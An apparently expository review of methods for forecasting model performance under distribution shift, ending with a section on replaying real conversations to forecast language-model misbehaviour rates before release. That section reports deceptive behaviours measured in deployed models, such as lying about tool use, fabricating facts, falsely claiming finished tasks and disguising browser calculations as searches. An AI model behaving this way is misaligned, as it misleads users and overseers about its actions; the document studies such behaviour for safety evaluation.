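Replacing φ with θ shifts the data distribution by at most ε‖φ − θ‖, where ε is the sensitivity constant and the shift is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant L limits how much the loss changes per unit of that distance. PR(θ) and DPR(φ, θ) are risks of the same model on two data distributions, so they can differ by at most L times the distance between those distributions. The developer must know both constants, and the distribution map must stay the same over time. The bounds also need an extra margin when DPR is estimated from a finite sample.

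Suppose Lε = 0.1 and the developer has three candidates.

| Candidate | Risk on present data | Distance from current model | Bounds on risk after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

Candidate B can't be the best, because its lower bound is above A's upper bound. The developer can't yet decide between A and C, and deploys A. A's realised risk is 0.19, and C's risk on the data that results from deploying A is 0.25. If C is at a distance of 0.3 from A, its risk after its own deployment is at least 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. This is higher than A's risk, so C is ruled out as well, and no user has been exposed to B or C.

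These bounds also guarantee that standard validation picks the better of two models after deployment if the lead it finds on present data exceeds Lε times the sum of the models' distances from the current one. For A and C that sum is 1.1, so A would need a lead of more than 0.11 for this guarantee, but it leads by only 0.02.

The bounds are too wide to help when the candidates are far from every deployed model or when people react strongly. If Lε = 1, C's bounds run from 0 to 0.92. Deploying more models narrows the bounds, but the number required grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, placing a deployed model within 0.1 of every point in a ball of radius 1 takes at least ten billion models. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much two neural networks differ. If a shift statistic determines the data, the developer can measure distance between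 statistics instead, and the same argument holds with a new sensitivity constant.

Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that ε is generally unknown. Past deployments show how far the data moved between particular models, but another pair the same distance apart might cause a larger shift. An estimate based on past deployments may therefore be too low, which can rule out the best candidate. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through differences in prediction error, which are easier to calculate than distances between distributions, but past errors still don't show the worst case. Outside shift adds further error, because when it is mixed with induced shift, as Lee and Zrnic describe, last year's data may differ from this year's even under the same model.

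### When to use the forecast

A forecast is accurate enough to choose between two candidates if its errors are small compared with the predicted gap between them. A developer who kept the forecasts for earlier models can estimate those errors. Suppose five past forecasts of accuracy were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points too high. The average error of two points is a bias that all candidates presumably share, so it shouldn't affect the ranking. The standard deviation around that average is about 1.6 points. If the remaining errors of two candidates are unrelated, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. A predicted gap of five points is more than twice that standard deviation, while a gap of one point is well within it.

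A reasonable decision rule is then:

1. If the forecast leader is ahead of every rival by more than about twice the standard deviation of the difference, deploy it.
2. If its lead is smaller, deploy the candidate with the best held-out score, provided that earlier held-out rankings have carried over to use.
3. If those rankings haven't carried over, or nobody has checked, run a limited trial of the leading candidates.

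Whether to require a lead of two standard deviations depends on the stakes. With normal errors and no prior reason to favour either candidate, a candidate that leads by one standard deviation is actually the worse one about one time in six, and a candidate that leads by two is worse about one time in 44. Five past forecasts give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and they come from models that the developer chose to deploy. A candidate unlike any of those models needs a larger lead.

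If there are too few past deployments to estimate an error, the developer can test how much the choice depends on the assumed map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a cautious version, in which the developer considers a set of maps around the best guess and picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk across the set. In the earlier two-class example, model A's predicted accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 92.5% depending on how people reacted, while model B's stayed near 83%. The cautious choice is B, but it gives up A's higher accuracy if people react favourably.

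Standard validation is a better fallback in some fields than in others. Nagarsekar and colleagues measured the rank correlation between validation loss and loss after deployment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, but 0.19 for predicting responses to unseen drugs and about zero on two protein tasks. On one of those protein tasks, combining the validation ranking with the activation score made the choice significantly worse, so an alternative signal should not be trusted just because the validation ranking is unreliable.

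The developer should also check that a lead on held-out data isn't due to chance. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares the current model with one challenger by counting the examples that only the challenger gets right and those that only the current model gets right. If the challenger is no better, each of these examples has at most a 50% chance of favouring it. If 39 examples favour the challenger and 21 favour the current model, the result is one that a fair coin would match or exceed, with at least 39 heads in 60 flips, only 1.4% of the time.

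Developers usually avoid running such a test on the examples that they used to choose the current model, because that model's score on them is inflated. Chen and Li prove that reusing these examples doesn't raise the chance of a false upgrade above the test's nominal level, since the inflated score makes the challenger less likely to win. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the developer fixed the challenger's training recipe without using them. Reuse allows up to twice as many comparisons for the same number of new evaluations. The test compares the models only on the present distribution, so it can't detect whether one will degrade more than the other.

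A limited trial can detect a difference in how candidate models would perform after deployment, but only if people react to the trial as they would to full deployment. A bank that applies a new model to 1% of its applicants won't learn what happens once most applicants know how to meet its criteria. Using each candidate in a separate region, for long enough that people there adapt to it, comes closer to reproducing full deployment, as long as the regions are similar and people in one don't respond to the model used in another.

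## Forecasting degradation from changes the model does not cause

When the model doesn't cause the change, every candidate receives the same new data, so the developer doesn't have to forecast a separate distribution for each one. Some of those data may exist before deployment. A hospital considering a skin-cancer classifier has its own photographs, though perhaps no confirmed diagnosis for most of them. For a language model, past user conversations can serve the same purpose. Several methods combine such unlabelled examples with the labelled held-out set to estimate a candidate's accuracy in the new setting. These methods are better suited to predicting accuracy at a new site than at a later date, because nobody has a sample of future cases.

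### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features has the same chance of each label as before. The developer can then make the held-out set resemble the new setting by counting some examples more heavily than others. This is importance weighting, a technique much older than deep learning. The weight of an example with features x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

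where p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the frequencies of such examples in the held-out data and in the new setting. A candidate's forecast risk is the weighted average of its losses on the held-out examples.

Suppose 80% of the held-out patients are under 60, compared with 40% at the new hospital. Younger patients then get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older patients a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| Candidate | Accuracy, under 60 | Accuracy, 60 and over | Held-out accuracy | Forecast accuracy |
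|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

Model A has the better standard validation score, but B has the better weighted score. With more than a few features, the developer can't just count cases, so they usually train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an example a probability g of being new, that example's weight is g/(1 − g).

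Large weights make the forecast noisy. If 200 older patients in a held-out set of 1,000 carry 60% of the total weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 500 patients.

### Thresholded confidence

The ratio of two distributions is hard to estimate for images or text. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, avoid it by using only the classifier's confidence, for example the highest probability it gives to any class. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

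1. Choose a threshold t so that the fraction of held-out examples with confidence below t equals the classifier's held-out error.
2. Compute the classifier's confidence on the unlabelled examples from the new setting.
3. Take the fraction of these with confidence below t as the forecast error.

Suppose a classifier is right about eight of ten held-out cases, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.60. Two of these are below a threshold of 0.75, which matches the error rate of 20%. On ten new cases the confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.73, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.55. Four of these are below the threshold, so the forecast accuracy is 60%. Averaging the new confidences would give a forecast of 79%, but the classifier is overconfident even on the held-out cases, where its average confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 80%.

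The number of cases below the threshold has to match the number of errors, both in the held-out data and in the new setting, but the two held-out cases below it need not be the two that the classifier got wrong. With the same threshold, the counts won't match in the new setting if the classifier is confidently wrong about some new kind of case.

On a range of image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their main experiments kept one classifier fixed and changed the data set, which tests whether the method can distinguish shifts that reduce accuracy from shifts that don't. Choosing between candidates is a different problem, because the same shift may affect two classifiers' confidences differently.

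### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use another quantity that needs no labels, the agreement between two models h and h′:

Agr(h, h′) = P[h(x) = h′(x)],

the fraction of examples on which both predict the same class. In its simplest form, the forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the agreement of each pair of models on the held-out data and on the new data.
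2. Convert every agreement to the probit scale by applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%.
3. Fit a straight line through the pairs: Φ⁻¹(Agr_new) = a·Φ⁻¹(Agr_old) + b.
4. Use the same a and b to forecast each model's accuracy: Φ⁻¹(Acc_new) = a·Φ⁻¹(Acc_old) + b.

Nothing guarantees that a line fitted to agreement also describes accuracy, but Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks and found that wherever the networks' accuracies before and after the shift lay close to a line, so did their agreements, and the two lines nearly coincided. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. This gives a forecast of 88.6% for a network with a held-out accuracy of 95%, and 81.4% for one with 90%. The line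 fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9% and 80.6%.

On benchmarks where the pattern held, the researchers' forecasts were off by at most two points on average. The agreement and accuracy lines do not always match that closely. On CIFAR-10.2, another new test set, their slopes differed by more than chance would explain. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line alone gives 87.6%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

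Because the line rises, the candidate with the higher held-out accuracy always gets the higher forecast, so this simple version can't change the ranking. It can still serve as a check on standard validation. If the agreements scatter widely around their line, the accuracies probably do too, and the held-out ranking is unreliable. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, and the corresponding line for accuracy explained 26%. A developer with few candidates can add saved versions from earlier in each training run, since their agreements fall on the same line. The candidates must be neural networks, because the agreement line didn't match the accuracy line for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods.

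### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Each of these methods works only if something stays the same, whether the relation between features and labels, the meaning of a confidence threshold, or the match between two lines. Garg and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Even a developer who knows the old distribution exactly, and the new distribution of features exactly, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the new setting. No label-free method is therefore reliable for every shift.

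The estimated share of ill patients can depend heavily on which type of shift is assumed. For example, a test for a disease is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half of all patients are ill, so 60% test positive. At a new hospital 84% test positive, and nobody knows yet who is ill. If this is label shift, 90% of the patients must be ill, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If it is covariate shift, the chance of being ill is still 75% after a positive test and 12.5% after a negative one, so 65% of the patients are ill, because 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.65.

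| Candidate | Accuracy today | New accuracy under label shift | New accuracy under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts illness if the test is positive | 80% | 88% | 77% |
| Always predicts illness | 50% | 90% | 65% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, but a different candidate is better in each, so the developer has to know why more patients test positive. An epidemic would suggest label shift. If family doctors have begun to refer mainly patients with a positive test, covariate shift is more plausible.

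Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) produced the same conflict with real estimators in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their model predicts which users of a music service will cancel, partly from how active they are. Recorded activity can fall because users are less active, which makes cancellation more likely, or because a fault in the data pipeline records zero activity for people who are as active as ever. They simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the fraction of cancellations the model correctly predicts. Besides importance weighting, they tested optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and assumes that the recorded features changed but the outcomes did not.

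| What changed | Error if the old score is reused | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline recorded zeros for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When both changes happened at once, the held-out score was a better forecast than either estimate.

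A few labels from the new setting can replace the assumption. Cases where two candidates give the same answer don't affect which is more accurate, so the developer needs labels only where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of 2,000 new cases. Labelling those 200 cases gives the difference in accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points from labelling 200 cases at random.

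### Estimators from 2026

Recent estimators mostly refine these ideas for cases where the originals do badly. *LEAP*, the 2025 method behind the selection test by Volpi and colleagues, is built for label shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses training data in which some classes are rare, so that a single confidence threshold mostly reflects the common ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate threshold for each class. It takes the held-out examples the classifier assigns to that class and sets the threshold so that the fraction above it equals the fraction classified correctly. The full version averages several such estimates, which use different measures of confidence.

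The researchers tested it on two image collections with simulated corruptions, such as fog or blur, and on a skin-lesion classifier they trained on one data set and applied to seven others from different institutions. The table gives the accuracy forecasts' average error in percentage points.

| Data | Average confidence | One threshold | One threshold per class | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
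| CIFAR-10, 95 corruptions | 32.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 95 corruptions | 46.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, 7 data sets | 20.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the ensemble's error was 3.09 points, against 4.86 for the best existing method tested. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues did not test agreement between models, so their results don't show which approach is better. They also chose which estimates to combine separately for each task, which may make the ensemble look better than it is. This kind of estimate is still unreliable under a large label shift. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, class-specific fitting reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still far too large for choosing between models. The researchers recommend labelling a small sample when the shift may be severe, and treat strong disagreement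 between the confidence measures as a warning that it is.

A second problem arises when the held-out labels are incomplete. Hospitals know the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctors ordered one, just as lenders see repayment only from the applicants they accept. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle these selective labels together with covariate shift. Let π(x) be the chance that the hospital has a label for a patient with features x. Each labelled patient then gets the weight

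(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) × (1 / π(x)).

In the earlier example with two age groups, suppose 90% of younger and 30% of older patients have labels. A labelled older patient then gets a weight of 3/0.3 = 10. Candidate A's unweighted accuracy on the labelled patients is 93%, because few of them are older. Its weighted forecast for the new hospital is still 80%. But only 60 of 1,000 patients are both older and labelled, and the forecast depends mostly on them, so it is about as noisy as an average over 160 patients.

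To reduce this noise, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict a patient's expected loss from the features. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients and use the weighted labelled patients only to correct the result. This also keeps the bias small if the weights and the loss model are both moderately accurate, because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors.

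The researchers tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and applied it to three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patient records were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and the missing labels so that they knew the correct answer. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrects only for covariate shift matched its typical total error at one hospital, and a method that corrects only for selective labels matched it at another. At the third, the total-error results were too uncertain to tell the methods apart.

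The estimators often disagreed when the outcomes were real laboratory results. For one marker of heart failure, the error observed on the source hospital's labelled patients was well below the combined forecast for two of the new hospitals. Nobody can tell which figure was right, because untested patients have no recorded outcome. The formula also assumes that the recorded features explain who gets tested. When the researchers made testing depend on an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcome, every estimator became biased.

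Both studies measured how close a forecast came to a given model's performance, but neither ranked candidates. They therefore don't show how often a developer would choose a better model by using forecasts instead of held-out scores.

### When the held-out ranking survives

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong linear relation between models' accuracy before and after many outside shifts. It held for new versions of well-known image collections, satellite photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras, across architectures, training settings and amounts of training data. Where this relation holds, held-out scores can rank the candidates correctly even if they greatly overestimate accuracy after deployment. Gardner and colleagues' results on tabular data, described earlier, show a similar trend.

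One explanation, which Baek and colleagues attribute to Mania and Sra, is that models tend to get the same examples wrong. If a weaker model rarely gets an example right that a stronger one gets wrong, a shift that makes hard examples more common will lower both models' scores without changing which model scores higher.

The relation has exceptions. Miller, Taori and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, where models with the same held-out accuracy can differ widely in accuracy at a new hospital. Baek and colleagues confirmed the Camelyon17 result and found a weaker relation on the wildlife pictures too, where the line explained 74% of the variation in accuracy, compared with more than 99% on several other data sets. They cite later studies that found curved relations and even negative ones, in which models that did better before the shift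 tended to do worse after it.

A tight line can also be unreliable for ranking close candidates. Suppose a developer compares many models whose later accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, and their deviations from the line have a standard deviation of one point. The line then explains 99.6% of the variation. But if the line predicts later accuracies half a point apart for two candidates, and their deviations from it are independent and normally distributed, the candidate with the better held-out score will turn out worse about 36% of the time.

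### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Developers usually choose between close candidates, because they have already discarded the weak ones. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found such differences between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The three CIFAR-100 classifiers in Demirel and colleagues' selection test showed the same pattern under induced shift.

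Models can score equally because the training data often contain several patterns that predict the label equally well. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks that recognise clean handwritten digits almost perfectly, one from small local details and the other more from the overall shape. Noise destroys the local details before it destroys the overall shape.

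The same study shows the limits of the obvious remedy, which is to test the candidates on mildly shifted data as well. The researchers trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using more than 20 training methods, and tested them at ten levels of noise. For four of the methods, the table gives the accuracy of the models that did best at noise level 4. The first two rows are small networks and the last two are larger ones.

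| Network and training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

At level 4, each pair is less than a point apart. At level 6, the gaps are 11 and 22 points, and the leader in the first pair has changed. Each figure averages only three models, and the results for ordinary training vary widely at level 6. But the same thing happened with many other methods and on artificially darkened photographs. A developer who tests at a single strength of shift may therefore learn little about performance under a slightly stronger one.

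### The size of a shift and the size of the drop

One could skip the accuracy estimate, measure only how different the new data are, and count a large difference as a bad sign for every candidate. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested this on PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches tissue images with text descriptions and can label them as tumour or normal. They used images from Camelyon17, with three hospitals that used the same scanner as the reference and two others with different scanners as new sites. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site and compared them with the ordinary variation between batches from the reference hospitals.

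| | First new site | Second new site |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Both sites shifted by about 25 times the ordinary variation on two other distance measures. The site with the larger Mahalanobis distance had no loss of performance. Such distances reflect any change in the images, including colour changes that don't affect the model's answer. Performance falls when a change moves tumour and normal images closer together on the scale the model uses to separate them, as happened at the first site.

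Confidence, measured here as twice the average distance of the predicted probability from one half, moved in the same direction as performance. This is only weak support for estimating performance from confidence, because the 40 batches come from just two sites, and an indicator that rose or fell at random would match the direction at both sites one time in four.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) covered many more conditions, all of them simulated. The two candidates were a small pretrained neural network and a standard statistical estimator, each used to estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal, which a receiver must do before it can decode the signal. The researchers set several alarms, of the kind developers run after release, to go off in 5% of time windows under the network's usual conditions. An alarm that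 responds to input changes went off in 43% of windows after a harmless change of channel, but in only 13% after another change that badly degraded the network. An alarm based on the network's internal activations went off in 59% of windows on an unfamiliar type of channel, where the network's error had hardly changed.

Estimating the error directly worked much better. Transmitters regularly send pilots, which are signals the receiver knows in advance. Darabi and colleagues hid some of the pilots from both candidates and compared each candidate's estimate with what the receiver measured at those pilots. An alarm based on this error went off in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones, compared with 38% and 31% for the input alarm. The candidate with the lower error on the hidden pilots also had the lower true error in 124 of 130 combinations of channel and signal strength. In the other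 six, the candidates' true errors were less than 0.9 decibels apart, a ratio of about 1.2. Scoring the candidates on pilots they had already used favoured the statistical estimator in 129 combinations, although the network was better in 40.

This is standard validation on data from the new setting, which is possible because pilots provide known answers wherever the receiver operates. But an accurate forecast of the wrong measure still leads to bad choices. When the channel changed repeatedly, a receiver that always chose the candidate with the lower error failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, while one that always used the statistical estimator failed on 16–17%. A larger share of the network's error than of the estimator's was in the direction that affects decoding. Choosing by error in that direction reduced the failures to 19–20%.

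### A validation lead that nearly vanished

When the data change over time, the developer must choose a model before any of the new data exist. Bhatt and Sharma (2026) studied such a case in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, using 46,564 Bitcoin transactions, each labelled as legal or illicit and dated to one of 49 periods. The share of illicit transactions fell from 14.3% in the first ten periods to 5.3% in the last nine. The candidates were a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

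The researchers first evaluated both models on a random 30% of all transactions, as in standard validation. They then retrained both on the first 34 periods and tested them on the rest. A false alarm costs 1 and a missed illicit transaction costs either 10 or 25. Each model flags transactions that score above a threshold, which the researchers chose to minimise the cost on the training data.

| Measure | XGBoost, random split | Logistic, random split | XGBoost, later data | Logistic, later data |
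|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.978 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.362 |
| Total cost, missed case = 10 | 834 | 2,682 | 3,488 | 5,359 |
| Total cost, missed case = 25 | 1,410 | 4,082 | 7,521 | 7,579 |

When a missed case costs 25, XGBoost's total cost is 65% lower than logistic regression's on the random split but less than 1% lower on later data. The later difference is too small to justify, for example, using a model that is harder to explain to a regulator. When a missed case costs 10, XGBoost's total cost is still 35% lower on later data.

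XGBoost also remains much better at ranking transactions by risk, as the first row shows, so most of the lost lead must come from the threshold. If scores were accurate probabilities, a developer facing a cost of 25 should flag everything above 1/26, or about 4%, but XGBoost's threshold was 38%. This is probably because XGBoost separates the training transactions almost perfectly, so a wide range of thresholds works equally well on them. A selection test should therefore evaluate each model together with its threshold, since a measure that depends only on ranking can hide a large part of the degradation. XGBoost's lead is also larger if the developer retrains often. When the researchers retrained both models for every period on the ten periods before it, XGBoost's average cost was 24% lower than the other model's at a cost of 25 and 44% lower at a cost of 10.

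Bhatt and Sharma then looked for a sign that could have warned the developer. For each period, they compared the cost of the logistic regression's threshold with the cost of the best threshold in hindsight. The excess cost was larger in periods when the model's scores were bunched together, and this relation was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 at a cost of 25). But they found no significant relation when they measured the spread of the scores on the training periods, the only data a developer has when choosing a model (p = 0.55). Measuring the spread requires no labels, so a developer could do it as soon as the new transactions arrived, but the model would already be in use by then.

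## Forecasting a language model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

Unlike most banks and hospitals, the developer of a chat assistant has a record of millions of recent requests from the people who will use its next model. Before releasing a candidate model, the developer can give it these requests and examine the replies. The aim is to forecast how often the model will misbehave, for instance by inventing search results or writing threats, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to each request. A second language model can grade the replies for misbehaviour.

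OpenAI published such a method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it and tests it on four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Most tests before release instead use prompts that people wrote or selected because they are likely to cause failures. A candidate that fails on 20% of such prompts may fail on one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million, so these tests alone can't predict how often it will fail in use.

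### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has tracked before.
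4. Add any new kinds to the list, write a grader for each kind, and freeze the graders. A grader is a prompt with which a language model labels replies for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method has a candidate model write the next reply to conversation prefixes from the deployment of an earlier model. The rate of a given misbehaviour in these replies serves as the forecast of its rate after the candidate's own release. If a grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. Each replay produces a single reply. Early experiments with several simulated turns brought no meaningful improvement.

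Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the other three models. They removed identifying details automatically and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the coding agent Codex, so the forecasts don't cover those uses. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine are deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

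The comparison in step 5 tests the forecast but not the grader. A grader that misses half of all cases will do so before and after release, so the two rates can agree even though both are far too low.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. This factor is the larger of the forecast and the realised rate divided by the smaller, so if the realised rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories in three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

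Much of this correlation comes from some categories being far more common than others, which the developer already knew. GPT-5.4's actual rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts the rare categories low and the common ones high will correlate well with them. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's unadjusted rates.

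Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, made up of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

| Realised change in the rate | Direction right, replay | Direction right, hard-prompt tests |
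|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The replay did much better than the hard-prompt tests on large changes, but no better on small ones. Part of its lead on large changes comes from one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the hard-prompt tests predicted no change in all three cases, and the researchers counted these ties as misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard-prompt tests in seven.

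Before release, a developer knows which rates the replay predicts will change by a factor of at least 1.5, but not which ones actually will. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the replay predicted a change that large in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten of them. It also got the direction right in ten of the other 15, where it predicted smaller changes. A large predicted change is therefore informative about the direction of the actual change, although the 27 comparisons come from only three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

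### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast that every rate will stay the same. This takes no extra work, and for GPT-5.4 the replay did not beat it. The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether the replay was better gave p = 0.66.

The score was the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. For rare events, a forecast p of a rate that turns out to be θ does worse than a perfect forecast by about

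θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p.

This penalty is proportional to the rates, so an error by a factor of two counts 20 times as much for a behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 turns as for one that occurs 10 times. A few common categories can therefore largely determine the average.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
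| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. These two results almost cancel out in the average score.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Without this category, the replay and the no-change forecast would have had almost the same average score. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current version of the method.

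The replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. When a rate barely changes, the no-change forecast is almost right by definition, while the replay adds errors of its own.

### What changed after registration

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Registration prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis once they know the results. After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

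They then found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the hard-prompt forecasts, which they had made by fitting past test scores to past rates in use. Correcting it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

| Version of the forecasts | Replay better than no change | Replay better than hard-prompt forecasts |
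|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the forecasts in the first row existed before release, and neither of their advantages is statistically significant. The second row is still a blind test of the method, but its forecasts came too late to help decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The researchers don't treat the last p-value as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

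The researchers had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate, and their audit of about 700,000 items from real use found none. If the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, this result rules out any that occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000. There is little evidence for the first assumption. The only new kind the researchers know of in these releases is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They established only afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it.

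### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by having it answer prefixes from its own deployment:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The first factor on the right compares real and replayed replies to conversations from the same period, so it measures the environment's error. The second compares replays of new and old conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, a replay of the new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 36. The environment accounts for a factor of 3 and the change in conversations for a factor of 1.2. When one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

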